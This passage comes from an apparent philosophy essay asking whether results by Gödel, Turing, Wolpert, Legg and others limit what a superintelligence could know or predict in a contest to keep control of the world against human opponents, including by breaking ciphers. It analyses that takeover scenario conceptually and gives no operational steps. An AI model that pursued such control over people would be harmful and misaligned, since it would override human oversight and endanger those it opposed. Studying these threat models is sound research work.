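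Results about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size don't establish how hard it is at a particular size. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of perfect chess on an ordinary board, which it estimates would take roughly 10^60 steps. Because that number is fixed, the problem counts as easy by the usual formal standard, though no computer could finish that many steps. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that a standard class of logic puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables, so puzzles of any practical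 size are as hard as they were before.

Chess also shows that a truth can follow from what an agent already knows and still be hard to derive. The best opening move follows from the rules, just as the eight further truths followed from the general's list. The general could draw those conclusions at once, but nobody can work out the best opening move from the rules alone. A superintelligence could likewise have all the information it needed and not have time to use it. This limit on computation does not depend on Cantor's argument.

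### Four objections

An agent can use a fact without also knowing that the fact is relevant. A thief who has the code to a safe and dials it will open the safe, even if the thief has never considered whether the code is relevant. By the rule for the value of information, a truth about relevance matters only if learning it could change what the agent does. This answers the objection that the list can never be finite because the agent must also know which facts are relevant, then know that those further truths are relevant, and so on for ever.

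Knowing which information is useful could sometimes be useful itself. If the thief finds five six-digit numbers in a drawer, it would help to know which one is the code, but choosing among five actions takes at most about 2.3 bits. Knowing which clues to trust could help too. But an agent can stop this regress at any level and act on its best guess, and going further often won't change the guess. The objection therefore fails, because nothing in the theory requires the agent to finish every level before acting.

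A better objection is that a contest might never end. Keeping control of the world could mean defeating new challengers forever, and no finite body of knowledge would cover them all. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that a further decision gives the agent more use for information, so a longer contest tends to require more knowledge. The objection is correct, but the agent doesn't need all this knowledge at once, so what matters is how fast it needs new information.

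*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) measures this with an entropy rate, the average number of new bits per period needed to keep track of the best action. The rate is low when past best actions are a good guide to the present one. If the better of two routes changes on average one day in a hundred, the rate is about 0.08 bits a day, or roughly 30 bits a year. With m actions, the rate is at most log₂ m bits per period. The total over any finite time is therefore finite, so Cantor's argument still doesn't apply. This doesn't settle whether an agent could keep up for ever, or see far enough ahead to make sure that it would.

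The most serious objection in practice is that an agent can't know in advance which facts will be relevant. A fact that looks useless today, such as the name of a guard's sister, may later help the agent get past the guard. The agent therefore has to learn more than it will use. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI, the theoretical ideal agent, handles this problem by exploring only where it expects the information to be useful and stopping once it is certain enough.

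Russo and Van Roy put a number on the cost in a simpler setting. Their agent repeatedly chooses among actions described by d known features, which determine each action's average reward through unknown weights. It uses Thompson sampling, which means picking each action with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action is at most

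√(H × d × T / 2)

where H is the entropy of the best action, here in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69). With a million actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 830. Raising the number of actions to a trillion increases the limit only to about 1,175, because the entropy at most doubles. An agent can thus begin with a vast number of possibly relevant facts and still learn what it needs at a moderate cost.

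But the conditions favor the agent. It knows which actions are available, its starting beliefs include the truth as a possibility, and it can make thousands of mistakes and carry on. Someone planning a surprise attack may get only one try. The list of actions may also be incomplete, as it would be if there were a third pass the general had never heard of. This objection points to real limits on how quickly any agent can learn from experiment and how much it can observe, but it does not revive Cantor's argument.

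The last objection is that the useful facts may include facts about the agent's own beliefs or predictions. Even a finite list can then contain a truth that the agent misses. Grim's example is the sentence "X does not believe that this sentence is true", where X is any knower. If the sentence is false, X believes a falsehood. So if X believes no falsehoods, the sentence is true and X doesn't believe it. X therefore misses a truth even if the list contains only this sentence.

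Most sentences like this make no difference to any decision. But suppose an enemy commander learns which pass a general expects to find unguarded, and sends troops there. The general needs only one bit of information, but whichever pass the general picks will be guarded. So even a finite body of useful knowledge is not always attainable. How much this matters depends on whether opponents can see a prediction and have time to react to it.

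### What do physical limits add?

Physics gives a separate reason to deny that any machine could know every truth. Aaronson mentions a rough upper limit, based on cosmology, of 10^122 bits on the information in any observable process. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so it can respond differently to only a finite number of questions. If there are infinitely many truths, it cannot know each one separately, whether or not Grim is right about sets.

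A superintelligence need not store its answers one by one. Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, may consist of having a procedure that can answer a large and possibly unlimited range of questions. Similarly, a short program for addition can compute far more sums than anyone could write down.

The physical limits are also much too high to keep a machine near the human level. The Bekenstein bound, one of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list, caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram inside a sphere one metre in radius, it is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. Even if each stored a thousand bits, which is probably too many, the bound would be more than 10^26 times the brain's total.

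Physical limits matter for an agent that tries to plan for everything. With 10 actions and 2 possible observations at each step, a complete plan written out entry by entry would exceed 10^122 bits at 404 steps. A superintelligence wouldn't need such a plan, just as a chess player doesn't write out a reply to every possible game. In the ten-step example, an agent that chose each action as it went would use only 10 of the plan's 1,023 entries, or about 33 bits instead of 3,400. But it would have to work out each action before its opponent's next move.

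## Can Gödel's and Turing's theorems hide a useful fact?

Claim 3 was that a superintelligence could settle any well-posed question. Theorems that Gödel and Turing proved in the 1930s show that nothing that runs as a program can do this. But both theorems are about infinite families of questions, and an agent in a contest has only finitely many to answer. It is less obvious whether either theorem could prevent the agent from answering one of those.

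### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops when given that input. Turing proved that no program can take the text of any program P and any input x and always halt with a correct answer to whether P halts on x.

The proof sketched earlier runs as follows in full. Suppose that H exists, and write a new program D, which takes the text of a program P and follows three instructions:

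1. Use H to find out whether P halts when given its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, loop for ever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that D halts, and stops if H answers that D never halts. H is wrong in both cases, so it doesn't exist.

This is the flipped diagonal again, applied to a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each entry records whether that program halts on that text. D does the opposite of the diagonal entry in every column, so it differs from every row.

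Other problems are unsolvable in general for the same reason. *What AI Cannot Solve* gives the example of deciding whether equations such as x² − 2y² = 1 have whole-number solutions. For every program there is an equation of this kind, usually far more complicated, that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts. So no program can decide whether every such equation has a solution. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do.

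### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem is about proof from a fixed set of axioms. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version applies to any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any such set, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

A slightly weaker version follows from the halting theorem. Suppose some axioms proved only true sentences about programs, and could prove or disprove every sentence of the form "P halts on x". A program could then check any given sentence of this form by going through all proofs in order of length until it found one that settled it. It would eventually find one, so it would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the axioms must leave at least one such sentence undecided.

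We also know that if the axioms can neither prove nor disprove "P halts on x", the sentence is false and P runs forever. If P did halt on x, we could run it to the end, and the record of the run would be a proof that it halts.

If a program will eventually stop, an agent can find that out by running it for long enough. But the agent may be unable to prove that a program will *never* stop, or more generally that some bad event will never happen. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, similarly concludes that they rule out "100%-guarantees" of security. That is a loss for anyone who wants a guarantee, but an agent can often win a contest without one.

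### Two readings of "undecidable"

People often take the halting theorem to mean one of two things:

- For every procedure, there is a question that it fails to answer correctly.
- There is a question that every procedure fails to answer correctly.

Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. But any finite list of yes-or-no questions that have answers is decidable in his sense. For one question, such as whether a particular program halts, one short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", and one of them is right. A million questions have 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers, and some program prints the correct one.

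We still don't know which program to trust. But this is ordinary ignorance, like a thief's ignorance of the code to a safe, and the halting theorem gives no reason to think it is permanent.

People easily mistake the first reading for the second. A 2025 Quanta article correctly explains that no universal procedure solves the halting problem, but then adds that "in some cases, no method will work". This is true if only proofs from some fixed set of axioms count as methods. But then it is a version of Gödel's theorem, and which cases are unsolvable depends on the axioms chosen.

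Gödel's first theorem is a better candidate than Turing's for hiding a fact, because it supplies a particular sentence that each set of axioms cannot prove. His second theorem gives a natural example. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the sentence expressing their own consistency.

### Adding axioms

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. But we can add "ZF is consistent" as a new axiom, and the enlarged system proves that sentence in one line. The enlarged system still meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, so it has another undecided sentence. We can add that one too, and so on without end.

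So a sentence is undecidable only relative to particular axioms. To decide it, we have to choose new axioms, and there is no general method for doing so. If a program could list all the axioms that we would ever be right to add, the complete list would itself be a system with an undecided sentence. A false axiom may also lead to false theorems. Some axioms are easier to accept than others. Anyone who relies on ZF already behaves as if it were consistent, so adding its consistency as an axiom assumes little more.

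An agent may not need a proof. A general who is 99% sure that a pass is open will usually do the same thing as one who has proved it.

### Halting before a deadline

In a contest, most questions about programs come with a deadline. If an enemy is running a program to break your code, you want to know whether it will finish before the spring offensive, and hardly care whether it would finish in a trillion years. You can always decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps.

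But this takes t steps, and the diagonal method shows that there is no general shortcut. Suppose a program F can determine whether any program P, run on its own text, halts within 2^n steps, where n is the number of characters in P. Suppose also that F never needs more than half that many steps. As before, D runs F on P and then does the opposite of what F predicts. When D is given its own text, F uses at most half of the time limit, which leaves D enough time to stop. If F answers no, D stops within the limit, and if F answers yes, D loops forever, so F is wrong either way.

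This is one instance of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that for any time limit a program could calculate, there is a problem that computers can solve but that no program solves within the limit. This seems more relevant to a contest than the original halting theorem, because it still applies when every question is finite. But like the halting theorem, it rules out a shortcut that works for every program and leaves open whether there is one for the program you care about.

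### How small can an unprovable program be?

We can use the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to test whether the limits that Gödel and Turing proved affect very simple programs as well as enormous, artificial ones. Each program is a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol it has one instruction, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With two symbols, a five-state machine has just ten instructions.

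The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt.

Some individual values can still be proved. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that to prove one, you have to exhibit a machine that halts after exactly that many steps and show that every other machine of the same size either halts no later or runs for ever. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó thought the fourth looked "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the next year Brady predicted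 that nobody would ever prove that this is the value of S(5).

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved this in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Most of the contributors to this online collaboration had no academic affiliation. Their proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each logical step, has verified it. General methods dealt with all but 13 machines, and those 13 needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before settling into an endless loop. A computer simulating a billion billion steps a second would need about 10^26 years to get that far, so the team had to find the loop by reasoning rather than by running the machine.

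Evidence short of proof had also pointed to the correct value of S(5). In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that value because nobody had found a longer run in thirty years, and someone could have made money betting on it well before anyone proved it.

The next value, for six-state machines, may be far harder to find. The longest known run of a six-state machine that eventually halts is more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of exponents, 2^2^2^…, whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. By August 2026 fewer than 1,000 six-state machines remained undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), but some of them seem to encode hard mathematical problems.

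Larger machines certainly do. A machine with 25 states can check the even numbers above 2 one by one and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It therefore halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Another machine can list everything that follows from ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but ZF can't prove that it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the smallest known machine of this type. The record was 7,910 states in May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. It then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, reaching 215 states on the 21st. ChatGPT helped to find two of those four machines, and Claude helped to write formal proofs for three.

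| States | What mathematicians know about machines of this size |
|---|---|
| 4 | The longest run that ends takes 107 steps |
| 5 | The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps |
| 6 | The longest run that ends takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps |
| 25 | One machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 215 | One machine halts only if ZF is inconsistent |
| 493 | One machine halts only if a much stronger set theory is inconsistent |
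| 744 | One machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false |

So ZF can't establish the value of S(215), or of S(n) for any larger n. The true threshold may be much lower, since Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't establish even S(20). The stronger theory adds an axiom about extremely large infinite sets, which lets it prove that ZF is consistent and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts. But it can't prove that the 493-state machine never halts.

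A threshold of 215 means that there is at least one machine of that size whose behavior ZF cannot settle, but we can infer little from it about other machines. The last row gives an example. The machine for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, needed 744 states, far above the threshold. Yet the hypothesis has now been proved, so we know that this machine never halts.

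The behaviour of the 215-state machine could matter to a decision if someone wired a bomb to it, set to go off when the machine halts. The defenders could not prove from ZF that the bomb would never go off. But they would have about as much reason to believe it never would as they have to trust mathematics, and they could also disconnect the bomb.

### Secrets and slow computations

A problem is undecidable if no general method for solving it exists, and intractable if the available methods take too long to be useful. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* observes that nearly all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the practical question is how quickly they can be solved. Cryptography is a good place to test this, because a cipher is designed to hide a useful fact from a capable opponent.

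A secret key is a finite string. If an attacker can recognise the right key on finding it, trying every possible key must eventually succeed, so undecidability can't protect the key. All of the protection comes from the time required. With a 256-bit key and a billion billion guesses a second, the search would take about 10^51 years on average. (There is a cipher, the one-time pad, that survives even unlimited guessing, because every message of the right length fits some key and the attacker can't tell which is real. But then the attacker lacks information, and undecidability still has nothing to do with it.)

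*What AI Cannot Solve* proposes looking for ciphers based on undecidable problems, in the hope that they would withstand AI better. It acknowledges that a usable cipher needs secrets its owner can generate and use quickly, and that the cases the cipher uses may be easy to solve even if no program can solve every case of the problem. Its example hides one bit using a system of quadratic equations whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1. This restriction makes the problem decidable, so the cipher is safe only if solving such equations is slow.

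RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on such an assumption. Its public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes. In a toy case, N is 55 and the other part of the public key is 3. To encrypt the message 2, you cube it, giving 8. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and then find the private key 27, because 3 × 27 is one more than a multiple of 40. Raising 8 to the power 27 and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still quick, but no published method can factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

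### P versus NP

The general form of this question is P versus NP. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can *check* in polynomial time. The question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

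The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does instantly. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try.

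Gödel saw the connection with his own theorem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, he asked how hard it is to tell whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. This is decidable, since a computer could check every string of up to n symbols, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay before it finished. Gödel noted that if a much faster method existed, machines could replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, "apart from the postulation of axioms". The incompleteness theorem would still apply to such a machine, but that limit would hardly matter.

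P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believed P ≠ NP but that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far", partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of P ≠ NP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Both proofs show that the number grows faster than any polynomial, but not that it grows exponentially (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

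An answer to P versus NP might change a contest less than expected. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still do well on all the cases we care about. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some cases of certain problems are hard. A cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find, so the proof would not show that any existing cipher is secure.

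### The lattice attack

Large quantum computers could break RSA, so the US government has adopted new standards that should resist them. Two of these are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of ML-KEM depends on how hard it is to solve a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors.

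In November 2026 an internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on certain problems about lattices with extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,024 is about 10^30, compared with about 10^308 for 2^n. These figures illustrate the growth rates and are not estimates for the attack itself. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a theoretical breakthrough can still leave practical cases out of reach.

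The next discovery may do more damage. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, thought it would be "astonishing" luck if the new AI mathematicians damaged none of the current cryptographic protocols. Anthropic had already reported in July that Claude helped improve attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a signature standard, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, though neither result endangered a system in use.

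Intractability therefore matters far more than undecidability in a contest, but it is a less dependable limit. Turing's theorem applies to every possible program, whereas a given cipher may be hard to break only because people haven't yet found the right algorithm. A superintelligence would be good at finding algorithms, so it would have the best chance of overcoming intractability, the limit that protects useful secrets.

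Some limits on speed are permanent, and AI has begun to prove them. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). That is far below the school method's n³ or so, but no intelligence will ever get the exponent below 9/4. Another of the year's results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is as hard to find as the solution to any problem in NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) reports that this result came with a computer-checked proof that apparently no human yet understood. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence has no method for these problems that is always both fast and accurate. It could still beat its opponents by finding better approximations than they do in the cases that come up.

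### Long open, but not undecidable

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that a question can have a proof even when the best mathematicians have failed to find one for a century. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it stayed open for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Alpöge obtained it from Anthropic's models. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

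*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof, which was too long for anyone to read. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. The communities certified it the next day.

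In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, 2026). The problem and the Riemann hypothesis were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Both had been open because nobody had found a proof.

Gödel's theorem still guarantees that some open questions have no proof from the usual axioms, and there is no general test for telling which. Fortnow is pessimistic about P versus NP because there is no good approach to it, not because of undecidability. A reader replied that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which mathematicians later proved. The reader added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months.

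Even if a famous conjecture turned out to be undecidable, the loss might be small. Suppose that ZF can neither prove nor disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Then the 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample never halts, because a halting run would disprove the conjecture. So every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and an agent that needed the two primes for a particular even number could find them by searching.

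## Can a predictor be defeated by what it predicts?

Claim 4 was that a superintelligence could predict any event. A box that is easy to build is enough to refute it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes the box, which has a red light and a green light. It takes as input a prediction of which light it will turn on, and then turns on the other one.

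Suppose an intelligence like the one Laplace imagined has to predict what the box will do. Its universe is deterministic, which means the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. The intelligence knows the laws and the state, and it can calculate as fast as it likes, so it should predict correctly. But it has to feed its prediction into the box, and the box then makes the prediction false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

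The box is a simple counterpredictive agent, meaning an agent or device that learns a prediction of what it will do and then does something else. The intelligence is an embedded predictor, meaning it is part of the world it predicts, so its predictions can affect what happens. Any machine humans build will be one too.

### Does anyone have to announce the prediction?

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) describes a version in which nobody announces anything. He considers a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets, which he thinks is common "in cards, business, love, and war". She is rational, knows what information the predictor has about her, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will choose option A, she can work this out and will then choose B. So the information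 implies either a false prediction or none at all.

Secrecy doesn't help the predictor, because there is no correct prediction for it to make. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

The predictor can't succeed by working out what it would have predicted and then predicting the opposite, because she duplicates the whole calculation, including the reversal, and acts against the final prediction. But Scriven allows that if she wrongly believes she has all the predictor's information, the predictor may be able to work out what she expects it to predict, and from that what she will do. A superintelligence with secret sources could exploit this mistake.

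David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. They saw no reason to think that both ever could. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, which depends on how much she calculates. She has to duplicate the predictor's calculation, so the more either side calculates, the more the other has to. If each side needs at least ten more steps than the other has in order to finish, for example, either side could have enough, but not both.

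Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor, some possible chooser would defeat it, but they denied that any single chooser could defeat every predictor. The halting theorem has the same structure, since every program fails on some question but there is no single question on which every program fails.

The weaker result is enough to refute claim 4, because a predictor that would fail against even one possible chooser can't predict everything. In an actual contest, however, the outcome depends on which side can out-calculate the other, and a person trying to duplicate a superintelligence's reasoning very likely won't finish.

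### Knowing the answer but being unable to give it

More computing power doesn't help against Ismael's box, because the box hardly calculates anything and only has to receive the prediction before it acts. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces this version to a pair of equations. At a fixed time the predictor writes down P, either 0 or 1, and later the agent performs an action A, also 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A, but the agent sees P and does the opposite, so A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

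Now suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and anyone who knows the setup can work this out, including the predictor. So the predictor knows what the agent will do but can't write it down without making it false. The agent has defeated its announcement, not its knowledge. (An agent wired to the predictor's memory would be worse, because the predictor couldn't even store the right answer there without making it false.)

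Rummens and Cuypers contrast embedded predictors with external ones, which would observe the universe from outside. An external predictor can predict that P will be 0 and A will be 1. The agent can't react to this prediction because it isn't an event in the universe. Determinism guarantees that an external predictor could succeed, but not that an embedded one could.

The setup resembles Turing's proof, in which a program runs a supposed halting predictor on its own text and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, sets out the parallel and reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers considers it relevant to solving the paradox. The parallel fits Scriven's version fairly well, since his chooser also has to run the predictor's calculation. It fits the box less well, because Turing's problem is undecidable, whereas anyone who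 knows what is going into the box can tell what it will do. All of these cases involve a reversal, which can defeat a prediction even when nothing about the situation is uncomputable.

Imprecise measurement doesn't explain the failure either. Dorst points out that a builder could make the device insensitive to small errors, for instance by having it turn on the green light whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with slightly inaccurate data could then have all the information it needed and still announce the wrong colour.

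### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert has generalised the result to anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. He introduced his framework in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) and gave a simpler account in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017).

Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, defined on U. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it must answer, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition requires nothing else, so the device could be a person, a computer or a whole laboratory.

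Now take some feature of the world, Γ, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *infers* Γ if it can reliably answer whether Γ has any given value. More exactly, for every possible value γ there must be a setup x such that:

in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

Wolpert's smallest example has three possible histories. With some weather added, it looks like this:

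| History | Question (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

The device infers the weather because its answer is correct in every row and there is a question for each kind of sky. This standard is generous, because a device can meet it even if it is right by accident.

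Even so, every device fails to infer something. Let Γ be the device's own answer, Y, and suppose the question is whether that answer will be no. To be correct, the device would have to answer yes in exactly the histories where it answers no. No setup can achieve this, so the device does not infer Y.

This is the whole proof, and it works for three histories as well as for infinitely many. It doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It would apply in a finite, classical universe, even to a device that could solve the halting problem. It would still apply if somebody programmed the correct answer into the predictor's computer beforehand, because the predictor must still reach the right conclusion after reading the output. A team of devices can't fill one another's gaps either, since the team counts as a device and has a gap of its own.

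The unanswerable question may not look like a question about the device. Wolpert imagines asking Laplace's intelligence, before noon, whether the universe at noon will be outside a certain set of states. The set contains only the states that result if the intelligence answers yes. The question is about the physical world at noon, but either answer would be wrong.

A question like this matters when an opponent makes something valuable depend on the answer, as with the general whose enemy learns which pass to guard. Suppose a guard can read a thief's forecast of which of two vaults will hold the gold, and always moves the gold to the other one.

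So the first step of the reply to the objection (R1) needs correcting. It mentioned only totalities, but the location of the gold is a single fact about a finite situation. A narrower version of the reply is defensible:

- R1 (revised). The theorems rule out complete knowledge of certain totalities, guaranteed correctness across them, and guaranteed correctness about particular events that depend on the predictor's answer in a way that falsifies it.

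The rest of the reply then holds only if opponents can't make the important events depend on the machine's answers, or if the machine can win without predicting those events.

### Can two devices predict each other?

Wolpert's other main theorem is that no two *distinguishable* devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

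To see why, suppose that Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. If Bob is asked whether Alice will say yes, his answer always matches hers. If Alice is asked whether Bob will say no, her answer is always the opposite of his. Because they are distinguishable, there is a history in which both are asked these questions. In that history Bob's answer would be both the same as Alice's and the opposite of it, which is impossible.

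This theorem is much less comforting to humans than it sounds, because it rules out only mutual prediction and allows one device to infer the other. In any group of pairwise distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others, and a superintelligence would be the obvious candidate. If it could infer all its human opponents' answers, the theorem would imply that none of them could infer all of its answers.

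Both results concern certainty, which a general or a thief can usually do without. In Wolpert's probabilistic version, a device scores 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss, averaged over the possible questions. Two distinguishable devices can both score as close to 1 as you like. In his example, the clashing combinations of questions are possible but rare. If they come up 4% of the time, each device scores about 0.98.

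A serious limit returns if each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other device's. The product of the two scores then can't exceed 1/4. Both devices can score 1/2, for instance, if each always answers one question correctly and guesses at the other, which makes it right three times in four. If one device is always right about the other, its partner can only guess, because the first device's answer is equally likely to match or contradict the partner's, and the partner has no information about which.

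### Can the best possible predictor do better?

One test case is AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights as it makes observations, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments using the initial weights. In this sense AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

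AIXI would still fail to predict which light the box turns on. An environment that rewards an agent for announcing the right colour is computable, but no agent ever earns the reward, because the box never lights the colour announced. No agent could do better than AIXI there, so AIXI is optimal even though it is wrong every time.

AIXI also can't represent itself as part of its environment, because its hypotheses include only computable worlds and it isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent extension of the theory to agents embedded in a world with others like them.

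AIXI predicts sequences of observations using a method invented by Ray Solomonoff. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) distinguishes two standards for calling a predictor universal. The first is that it is reliable for every sequence a computer could generate, and the second is that it is as reliable as any computable predictor. In a contest, it is enough to predict better than your rivals, so the second standard seems more relevant.

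No program can meet either standard. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers any program p that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, with unlimited time and memory. He constructs a sequence that makes p wrong at every step:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

For example, suppose that p begins by predicting 0 and afterwards always predicts a repeat of the last digit. The construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…, which another program could easily predict, so p isn't as reliable as its rivals. But the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats the better program. Making p guess at random doesn't solve the problem, because the construction can estimate the probability of each guess and choose the less likely digit. The program is then right at most slightly more than half the time.

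Legg also shows that for any level of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence, some predictor eventually learns every sequence up to that level. Such a predictor must itself be roughly that complex. No short, elegant program can therefore predict everything, but however complex a predictor is, a more complex one can predict more. The theorem doesn't limit machines to predicting about as well as humans.

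### Could a weaker opponent do this?

Legg's construction produces each digit by running the predictor and flipping its prediction. The program that does this, which I'll call the spoiler, is hardly longer than the predictor, because flipping a digit takes only a few extra instructions. But it needs the predictor's program, all the predictor's data and at least as much computing power as the predictor.

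A much weaker opponent probably won't have these. Suppose a superintelligence takes an hour to make a prediction, on computers a thousand times faster than its opponent's. Even with a perfect copy of the program and data, the opponent would need a thousand hours, or about six weeks, to reproduce the prediction, and it would have to act long before then.

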